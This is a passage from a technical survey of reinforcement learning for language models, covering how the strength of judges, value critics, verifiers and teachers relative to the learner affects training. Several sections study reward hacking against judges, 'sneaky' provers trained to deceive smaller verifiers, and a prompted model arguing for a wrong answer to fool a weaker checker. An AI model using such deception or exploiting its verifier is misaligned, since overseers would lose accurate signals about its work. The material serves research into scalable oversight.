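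Nearly all the judges were at least as large as their learners, but the gap account is most plausible for judges that are weaker than their learners. Wang used one task, small models and judges with no time to reason, and chose the plateau as a measure after seeing some of the results. So the experiment is evidence against the idea that a larger lead protects a judge that is already ahead of its learner. It doesn't show whether a judge that falls behind loses anything besides accuracy.

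### How well a fixed test predicts the outcome

If the judge's own skill matters most, the obvious way to choose a judge is to test it on a fixed set of answers before training. Wang looked for a better predictor than AUC by screening eight alternatives and testing the best one on three new judges. AUC ranked all three correctly and the alternative didn't, but a random ordering would be correct one time in six.

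A judge's accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how well it works in training. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of a reasoning judge as it trained. The copy at step 250 was 79.2% accurate and the one at step 300 was 82.3%, but the earlier copy trained the better learner. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that judges that penalised suspected cheating had similar accuracy on a fixed test, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Extra reasoning helped one judge and hurt another.

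These findings are compatible with Wang's if a fixed test can identify a poor judge but can't rank good ones. AUC in Wang's pairings ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, a range wide enough to show large differences in skill. The judges that Wong and colleagues compared were all far larger than their 4-billion-parameter learner and scored nearly the same on the test, so they differed in how they graded answers that the learner had not yet begun to write.

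## How small a value critic can be

A value critic only predicts the reward that a reward model or judge gives the learner. Its mistakes therefore harm training in a different way from mistakes in the reward itself, and it can be much smaller than the learner.

Value critics are a standard part of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. The critic reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the score that a separate checker or reward model will give. PPO subtracts this prediction from the actual score to get the advantage.

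### A good and a bad prediction

Suppose a learner can start a maths problem with algebra or with a diagram, and picks each half the time. Algebra leads to the right answer 90% of the time and a diagram 70%. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected reward before the choice is 0.8. The table shows changes to the adjustable number that controls how often the learner picks algebra.

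| Critic's prediction | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Average push towards algebra | Variance of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (accurate) | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.0375 |
| 0.2 (far too low) | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1275 |

On average, both critics push the learner towards algebra equally strongly, but with the bad critic, the learner needs about 3.4 times as many answers to get an equally steady update.

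The average stays the same because the learner's probabilities always sum to 1. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, write the prediction's contribution to the average update as

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,V(s)\big]=V(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0$$

where s is the prompt and the answer so far, a is the next choice and V(s) is the prediction. The result holds only if the prediction doesn't depend on the choice that the update is assessing. A critic that could read the finished answer might predict its reward exactly, and then every advantage would be zero. That would be a form of gradient starvation, but its cause would be leaked information rather than a critic that was too capable.

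Critics can also introduce bias, because PPO often uses later predictions in place of the final reward, which is called bootstrapping. If the reward comes only at the end and future rewards aren't discounted, the usual formula is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V(s_t). With λ = 0, the advantage is the change in the critic's prediction from one step to the next. Suppose a step raises the true chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, but the critic's prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.3. With λ = 0, the step gets an advantage of −0.2 instead of +0.2, and sampling more answers won't correct the error.

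Even then, the checker defines success, and training keeps moving the critic's predictions towards the rewards that the learner actually receives. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this makes value critics resistant to reward hacking, since their predictions don't change the objective on average. That is strictly true only without bootstrapping. With bootstrapping, an update can favour steps that the critic overrates, but the learner receives no extra reward for taking them.

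The two worries about the strength gap therefore don't apply to value critics in their usual form. A very accurate critic gives small advantages only where the outcome was already nearly certain. A weak critic makes learning slower or less accurate, but the learner can't raise its reward by fooling the critic.

### Predicting this learner's success

A value critic must predict how often a particular learner will succeed, which differs from knowing the right answer. For example, a chess grandmaster can see that a beginner has a winning position and still misjudge whether the beginner will win.

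Shan and colleagues tested how well critics could predict the value of partial maths solutions by a learner, Qwen3-8B-Base. They had the learner finish each solution several times and took the average result as the true value. GPT-5's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when the prompt also gave the learner's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter critic that was trained on the learner's results and given the same extra information had an error of 0.051. GPT-5 is a far stronger model but was the worse critic, so general ability is a poor measure of the gap between critic and learner here.

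### Critics smaller than the learner

In many PPO systems the critic is as large as the learner, which roughly doubles the memory needed for model parameters. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried smaller critics on maths problems, using Qwen3 models.

| Learner | Critic | Learner's size relative to each critic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | One 0.6B | 13 times | Learner improved, but less than with a learner-sized critic |
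| 8B | One 1.7B | 5 times | Learner improved |
| 14B | One 1.7B | 8 times | No reliable learning |
| 14B | One 4B | 3.5 times | Learner improved |
| 14B | Two 1.7B | 8 times | Learner improved |

The 14-billion-parameter learner evidently needed a critic, or a pair of critics, above some minimum capacity. That minimum isn't a fixed fraction of the learner's size, because a critic 13 times smaller than its learner helped while one 8 times smaller failed. The training problems also differed, since the 0.6B critic worked on a sample of 5,000 questions and the 14B experiments used a harder set. Liu and colleagues suggest that small critics do poorly partly because they are unfamiliar with the long reasoning that larger models produce.

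A second small critic helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two critics' errors each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2, so averaging halves the variance when the errors are independent and doesn't reduce it when they are identical. Liu and colleagues started two critics from the same pretrained model and trained them on the same answers. The critics' predictions were almost identical, and averaging them helped little. The researchers then split the learner's answers to each prompt evenly between the critics, so that both saw every prompt but trained on different answers. The average of these critics' predictions guided the learner better. Using more than two critics brought no comparable gain.

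The second critic may not explain all of the 14B result, because the full method also uses disagreement between the critics to decide which parts of an answer to learn from. It skips the 20% of positions where the critics agree most, and stops encouraging exploration at the 20% where they disagree most. With the full method, two 4B critics did best, about 3 points above GRPO, which uses the group's average reward instead of a critic.

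*HiPER* (2026) compares critic sizes more cleanly, using agents that do household tasks in a text simulation. A 7-billion-parameter learner completed 97.4% of tasks with a 7B critic and 96.1% with a 1.5B critic, a difference within the noise between runs. A 1.5B learner completed 95.3% with a critic of its own size but only 87.5% with a 0.5B critic. The critic's own ability explains these results better than the size gap between critic and learner does, because the 8-point drop occurred when the learner was three times the size of its critic, while a learner nearly five times the size of its critic lost almost nothing.

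Critics can be even smaller relative to the learner if their task is easier. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary critics could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions only near the end of a long answer, so the credit for a step depended more on its position than on its contribution. Their critic instead reads only the prompt and predicts whether the learner will solve it. A 7-billion-parameter learner averaged 58.1% on five maths tests with a 7B critic and 58.6% with a 1.5B one, compared with 56.4% for standard PPO. The smaller critic also cut memory use by 12.8%.

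Making an ordinary critic larger may not make it more accurate. Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict the success of a frozen 8B learner. The critics' errors were nearly the same at every size and varied sharply between runs. Critics that reasoned in writing before predicting were more accurate, and they improved with size. Shan and colleagues attribute the ordinary critics' lack of improvement to a limit on what a network can compute in a single pass, which extra parameters don't remove. Their reasoning critic raised the learner's average maths score from 50.4% to 51.9%, but each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation.

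Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that an 8B learner's peak score rose steadily with critic size, even though their critics predicted without reasoning. The two results may be compatible, because Shan's critics could train on a fixed learner until they stopped improving, while Liu's had to keep up with a learner that was still changing. Larger critics might adapt faster, although neither study tests this.

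### Extra information in place of size

Explained variance measures how well a critic predicts rewards:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

G is the reward the learner received, and V is the critic's prediction of it. Explained variance (EV) is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant prediction. If half the answers are right, and the critic predicts 0.8 for those and 0.2 for the wrong ones, the variance is 0.04 for the errors and 0.25 for the rewards, so EV is 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84.

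A large critic's EV can be far below zero if the critic is trained badly. *T1* (2026) pairs a 122-billion-parameter learner with a critic of the same size. In its preliminary runs at 27 billion parameters, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the learner's increased EV from −39 to +0.11. *EasyPPO* (Gonzalez, 2026) also identifies the critic as a major source of instability, and reports relative gains of 2% to 15% over standard PPO from changing how the critic is trained.

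Liang and colleagues improved the predictions by giving the critic more to read. Their method, πPPO, has the learner write eight answers to each prompt. When the critic assesses one answer, it can also read two of the other seven, usually one marked right and one marked wrong. If all seven are wrong, it also gets the correct final answer. The learner never sees this material. Excluding the answer being assessed keeps its outcome from leaking into the prediction.

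| Training method | EV, 4B learner | Accuracy, 4B learner | EV, 8B learner | Accuracy, 8B learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learner-sized critic | 0.446 | 43.5% | 0.564 | 47.9% |
| πPPO, learner-sized critic | 0.692 | 50.3% | 0.659 | 51.6% |
| πPPO, small critic | 0.655 | 47.8% | 0.632 | 49.9% |

The small critics had 0.6 billion parameters for the 4B learner and 1.7 billion for the 8B learner. They predicted rewards better than ordinary critics about five to seven times their size, and their learners did better on five sets of competition problems. Shrinking the critic still lowered accuracy by 2.5 and 1.7 points.

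Most of the benefit seems to come from the contrast between right and wrong attempts. Giving critics the same size as the learner only the correct final answer produced accuracies of 45.6% and 48.5%, not far above ordinary PPO. Removing the right and wrong labels, or using two attempts with the same outcome, also eliminated most of the gain.

A higher EV doesn't guarantee a better learner, though. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave a critic the reference answer and a worked solution. Its EV at the last token of an answer was 0.97, compared with 0.53 for a critic without them. Yet the accuracy of learners trained with the two critics never differed by more than 0.9 points. The critics predicted almost equally well near the start of an answer, so the extra information improved predictions mainly after the learner had made most of its choices.

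### When a critic is worth having

The main alternative to a better critic is to sample more answers. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Larger batches average away noise but not bias, so they expected a critic to help most when batches were small. They approximate how closely an update points in the ideal direction by

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

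where B is the number of answers per update, ν measures noise, and c is the closeness that an unlimited batch would reach. For an invented example, take a critic with c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a critic-free method with c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers, the critic gives 0.57 and the alternative 0.30. With 10,000 they give 0.80 and 0.95, and the lines cross at 1,500.

The language models followed roughly this pattern. The table shows average test scores for a 3-billion-parameter model on maths and a 4-billion-parameter agent that works in a computer terminal. With heavy bootstrapping, the final reward has almost no direct influence on the advantages of the earliest tokens in a long answer, while with light bootstrapping it keeps a weight of at least about 14%.

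| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, light bootstrapping | PPO, heavy bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 46.0 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 46.9 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | not tested |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | not tested |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | not tested |

Critics stayed useful at larger batch sizes when tasks took more actions. In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 attempts when each attempt lasted 5 actions, at 256 when it lasted 25, and at 65,536 when it lasted 200. In a harder running simulation with 200 actions per attempt, lightly bootstrapped PPO still beat GRPO at the largest batch size.

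In the terminal task, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Critic pretraining would add about 50 GPU-hours, but PPO's total would still be less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 attempts, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. The terminal results come from a single training run for each setting.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) also found critics useful when answers are scarce. With one answer per prompt, its critic-based method matched or beat a group-based one on maths, for learners with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues didn't vary the size of the learner or critic, so their results don't show how a smaller critic would change the batch size at which GRPO catches up. A smaller critic would take less compute to run, but if its predictions were worse, GRPO might catch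 up at a smaller batch size.

### Why the threshold doesn't carry over to judges

Liu and colleagues found a threshold between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for a single critic with a 14B learner, but this is a poor guide to how large a judge should be. Their learner's reward came from checking its final answers, so the critic only had to predict well enough to steady the updates. A judge's systematic errors change which answers earn a reward, and larger batches make the learner follow those errors more reliably. A frozen judge also lacks the correction that a value critic gets by continuing to train on real rewards.

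*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took a critic from an ordinary PPO run on maths problems, froze it, and used its calibrated predictions as the only reward. With these predictions as a continuous reward, the learner at first did better than one trained by PPO with the real checker, but then lost the gain. The critic had been good enough to support training while the checker set the reward, but not to replace the checker safely.

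## Small verifiers trained against larger solvers

A verifier that sets the reward has to catch the solver's mistakes, which gets harder as the solver improves. One response is to keep training the verifier on the solver's latest work. In one experiment, this kept a verifier useful even though it was pretrained with only a thousandth of the solver's compute.

### Stronger solvers make less obvious mistakes

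In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each verifier saw the problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

Nearly every verifier caught a smaller share of wrong answers when the solver was stronger. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the drop isn't simply due to strong solvers failing only on the hardest problems. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of right answers, and this share rose slightly with the solver's strength.

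The likely explanation is that strong and weak solvers make different kinds of mistakes. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, which a verifier can detect without following the whole argument. A strong solver might miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues had a language model look for surface-level errors, and it found fewer in stronger solvers' work.

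Better problem-solvers were also better verifiers on average, but not at every level of difficulty. The relationship was nearly linear for problems of medium difficulty, but on hard maths problems verification accuracy levelled off at about 65% however capable the verifier was. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems 39.1% of their wrongful rejections involved a mistake in their own solution.

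These results give some support to the gap account of judge hacking, because the same verifier became less accurate as the solver improved. But strong and weak verifiers both lost accuracy, so the solver's strength may matter more than the gap between it and the verifier.

### When a weak verifier does as well as a strong one

Zhou and colleagues also used verifiers as filters. A solver wrote 64 answers to each maths problem, the verifier discarded those it judged wrong, and the researchers measured how much the share of right answers rose. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank on very easy and very hard problems, and when the solver was strong. But in those cases neither verifier raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 percentage points, so the weak verifier could replace the strong one mainly where neither helped much.

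A hypothetical example shows why filtering does little for a strong solver. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers. If the solver is right half the time and the verifier rejects 68% of its wrong answers, filtering raises the share of right answers from 50% to 74%. If a stronger solver is right 80% of the time but the verifier rejects only 17% of its wrong answers, filtering raises the share only from 80% to 81%.

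Filtering therefore narrows the gap between weaker and stronger solvers. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists have long studied how a weak verifier can check the claims of a much stronger prover. In an interactive proof, the prover does the hard work of building an argument, and the verifier only checks it piece by piece. The system must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

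Language models don't automatically have either property. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a model working near the limit of its competence may reject valid arguments and miss flawed ones. Models can often recognise a right answer before they can produce it, which gives some reason for optimism. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found this pattern in *The Future of Facts* when they taught eight models invented facts, although they distinguish this gap between recognising and producing facts from the gap in problems that require computation.

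*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested soundness without training either model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answer to a graduate-level science question and instructions to defend a wrong one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could question Sonnet for up to 12 rounds, and it accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs. When Sonnet was told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1%.

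These rates are low, but they cover only two strategies, both produced by prompting. A prover trained to win might find arguments that a prompted one doesn't. A verifier also needs to accept correct answers, and a low rate of accepting wrong ones doesn't show that it does, since a verifier that rejected everything would have a rate of zero.

### The prover–verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained both the solver and the verifier in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They wanted legible solutions, meaning ones that people or weaker models can easily check. They had first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People given 45 seconds per solution judged this model's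 work less accurately and more slowly than the original model's.

The game adds a smaller verifier and gives the prover two roles. The helpful role is to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role is to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. The same network plays both roles, with a different prompt for each.

Ideally, training achieves both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each solution the top score of 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives a score of 0 to every wrong solution that any prover of the same model class could write. The verifier therefore only has to resist provers as capable as the one it is checking. Kirchner and colleagues don't expect perfection, so in practice they look for a high acceptance rate for correct solutions and a low false-positive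 rate under a limited set of attacks.

They also prove that a verifier and prover can meet the ideal exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its scoring rule first and the prover then finds its best reply. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but real networks are more limited. Training also may not find the equilibrium.

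Each round of training has four steps:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. The researchers freeze the verifier and train the prover in both roles by reinforcement learning.
3. Training stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
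4. Both networks return to their original state. Only the solutions carry over, as training data for the next verifier.

The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

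The helpful role calls for correct solutions and the sneaky role for incorrect ones. Suppose four solutions have V′ scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and only the first and third are correct. Their rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1 in the helpful role, and −2, 1, −1 and −1 in the sneaky role. The third solution is correct but unconvincing, so its reward is −1 even in the helpful role.

A reward that put correctness before persuasion worked worse. It gave the verifier's score to solutions that suited the role and a fixed penalty to all others. The two roles then developed different writing styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the maths. With the first reward, a very small network could easily tell the roles apart late in the first round, but by the last round it did little better than chance.

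Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. One late solution correctly added the areas of three rooms to get 1,150 square feet, but then divided by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons of paint instead of three. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions more quickly and correctly in later rounds. By the end, it solved substantially more problems than the original model, and its solutions were as easy to check.

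### How large the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the strength gap directly, measuring it by the compute used in pretraining.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, solutions hard to read |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Much the same pattern of improvement across this range |
| Equal | Verifier no more robust in later rounds, accurate provers, solutions hard to read |

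With the smallest verifier, one solution to a question about a father's age rambled about "useful concepts" and ended with a sum of money. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that such a verifier may be too limited to check solutions at all. They also suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of an equal-sized verifier because the two models are so similar, which makes it harder for the verifier to become robust. An equal-sized verifier may also put less pressure on the prover to spell out its steps, since the verifier can follow almost anything the prover can, but the experiment doesn't test this.

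When the verifier and provers were the same size, the verifier stopped improving. The provers became accurate, so they had a usable signal, partly because the reward also used the known answers. Gradient starvation was therefore not the cause. This failure is nearly the reverse of the fear about GANs, where a discriminator gets so good that the generator stops learning.

The limits of the working range are uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues say they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of the failures. They tuned the mix of old and new solutions for a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute and reused it at other sizes. The human ratings at equal size came from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and might have become more practised or more tired. The comparison also includes no ratios between about 1/63 and 1, so the upper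 limit could lie anywhere in that range.

As in other experiments that vary only the evaluator, changing the verifier here changes both its ability and the gap between it and the prover. Lack of ability plausibly explains why the smallest verifier failed, but it can't explain why the verifier equal in size to the prover failed, because that verifier was the most capable one.

Within the working range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues took the verifiers from each of five rounds and trained new provers only to deceive them, using a different reward for each of three attacks. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute. Two of the three attacks kept working against a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute until the last round.

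A simpler version of the training was closer to ordinary training against a reward model. The prover had no roles, and its only reward was the verifier's score. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added its right and wrong solutions to the next verifier's training data. The verifiers' compute ranged from 1/10,000 of the prover's to the same amount. Larger verifiers led to higher peak accuracy and became robust in fewer rounds, although the verifier as large as the prover gained less from the repeated rounds than those with roughly 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's compute.

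When the verifier alone set the reward, there was no sign that the prover learned less from a larger verifier. The poor results at equal size concern whether the verifier becomes more robust and the prover's solutions stay readable. The simpler training didn't noticeably improve readability either, though that finding comes from the same flawed pilot study.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other's at about 80%. Legibility itself may reduce accuracy by less than this, because the model had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text.

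A similar tension appears among ordinary reasoning models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models. They then asked two much smaller models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, to finish each problem from an excerpt of the reasoning. They scored reasoning as more legible the more often the small models succeeded, averaged over excerpts of different lengths.

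More accurate models tended to write less legible reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for legibility. But there were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and came first for legibility.

Legibility also predicted how well a weak model could check the work, at least in maths. When the 3.8-billion-parameter model flagged solutions as wrong, it was right more often for models with more legible reasoning (correlations of 0.87 for natural mistakes and 0.90 for planted ones). On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, perhaps because a weak model can't check a fact it hasn't learned, however clear the reasoning is. The study compares existing models, so it doesn't show that making a model's reasoning more legible would make that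 reasoning easier to check.

### Separating the solving from the explaining

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested that a second model could turn an unreadable solution into a readable one. Kim and Lee built a game around this idea. They first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work for a smaller verifier and must keep the solver's final answer, even when it is wrong. A sneaky version of the translator receives the correct answer and must argue for a different one. As before, the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

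This could train the translator to make the solver's mistakes convincing. The reward partly guards against that by penalizing the translator when the solver's answer is wrong and the verifier gives the translation an above-average score. The higher the score, the larger the penalty.

Kim and Lee used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. On 1,024 new school maths problems, the results were:

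| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. This follows almost directly from requiring it to copy the answer. Showing that the translations are easier to check is harder, and the evidence for it is thin. The translations generally became shorter and better structured, and the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They also had less success in a preliminary trial with a verifier a third of the size.

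The ordinary game's score of 22.3% may overstate the tax. Kim and Lee note that their version of that game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which alone could have lowered its accuracy.

### Training the verifier as the solver improves

A more accurate frozen verifier delays exploitation but doesn't prevent it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner trained with GPT-4o-mini as its verifier peaked at step 200, while one trained with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended. But even GPT-OSS-120B kept giving credit that a panel of reference models rejected.

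Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, compared a frozen verifier with one that kept training. They had no answer key, and a single network acted as both solver and verifier. The solver attempted each problem many times. When most attempts agreed, they treated the majority answer as correct and used it to train both the solver and the verifier. When agreement was moderate, they used the majority answer to train only the solver. When few attempts agreed, the verifier checked the most common answers, and training skipped the problem if none passed.

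When the verifier trained along with the solver, its accuracy on validation problems rose steadily. A frozen verifier became less accurate as the solver improved, much as the verifiers in *Variation in Verification* did when they faced stronger solvers. With the full method, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six problem sets, compared with 32.7% when it learned from majority answers alone and 45.6% when it learned from the real answers. Not all of the gain over majority answers comes from the verifier, because the method also rewards variety in solution length.

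Theory supports training a verifier on what the solver writes in response to the verifier's decisions. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that checks reasoning one step at a time and asks for another attempt whenever it rejects a step. If it rejects a good step, the solver may write text that never appeared in the verifier's training data. The paper proves that a verifier trained only on records of the solver working with an expert can accept wrong steps far more often than one trained on the results of its own decisions. Accepting a wrong step is the more serious error because later steps build on it, whereas rejecting a good step often only requires another attempt.

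Training the verifier and solver together can fail in new ways. *$V_1$* (2026) describes an "empty solution loop", which can arise when the verifier trains on pairs of wrong solutions. A blank answer is easy to mark as wrong, so the verifier earns a high reward, and the solver may gradually produce more blanks. With safeguards against such failures, joint training produced a more accurate solver than ordinary reinforcement learning.

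Another risk of using one network for both roles is that an update meant to improve the solver can also make the verifier more lenient, which raises the reward without improving the answers. Dash and colleagues found that training the verifier on labelled examples wasn't enough to prevent this, so they also penalised it for marking checklist items as passed when the answer had failed them.

### More compute for checking

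A verifier can also stay ahead of the solver by using more compute on each verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a model to write full mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. Their verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

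They first trained the verifier to match the scores mathematicians gave to proofs. It could still give a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that didn't exist, so they trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. Including the meta-verifier's ratings in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

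Shao and colleagues then alternated between training the verifier and the prover. In each cycle, they improved the verifier, started the prover from a copy of the verifier's weights, and trained the prover on the verifier's scores. The prover also had to review its own proof, and 24% of its reward depended on the accuracy of that review. The verifier and prover had the same number of parameters throughout.

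As the prover improved, the verifier could miss flaws in its proofs when reading them only once. To label these proofs for the next cycle, the system ran many independent checks on each one, and the meta-verifier examined every reported flaw. A proof received the lowest score that any check gave it if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the checks giving that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

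Repeating a check catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms. In a hypothetical case where one check has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, eight independent checks have an 83% chance of finding it, and 64 almost never miss it. If each check also has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw in a perfect proof, 64 checks will raise at least one false alarm for 96% of such proofs. The meta-verifier is meant to remove these false alarms, and Shao and colleagues found that judging a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

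In the last two cycles, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. For each problem, the model started with a pool of 64 proofs, checked each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

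These scores show that a verifier no larger than its prover can support training to a very high level. They don't show how much the extra checking contributed, because the reported experiments include no prover trained with a frozen verifier or with fewer checks. It is also unclear why equal size caused trouble for Kirchner and colleagues but not for DeepSeek, because the two setups differed in several ways. The DeepSeek verifier reasoned in writing, its prover had no sneaky role, and the goal was correct proofs rather than proofs that a weaker reader could follow.

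Repeated checking also won't help if the verifier can't detect a flaw in a proof. The system will label the flawed proof correct and may use it to train the next verifier.

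## Copying answers from a weaker or a stronger teacher

A teacher gives the learner answers to copy instead of scoring the learner's own. The learner, called the student, trains to reproduce the teacher's labels, text or next-word probabilities. This changes both worries about the strength gap.

The usual loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, q. A language model gives every word an unbounded score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's logit for word a is

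$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a}=q_a-p_a$$

If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3, the gradient raises that word's logit with a size of 0.6, the difference between the two. The gradient is zero only when the two models agree, so a much stronger teacher doesn't leave the student without one, as a reward that scored every answer the same would. Reward hacking is also less of a danger, because the student isn't trying out answers and keeping the ones the teacher overrates. But the student can still learn the teacher's mistakes, and it isn't obvious how it could do better than the teacher.

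### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a student can outdo a weaker teacher. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had around ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
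2. Fine-tune a larger model on the weak supervisor's labels, mistakes included. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student outperforms its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which in this set-up is

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

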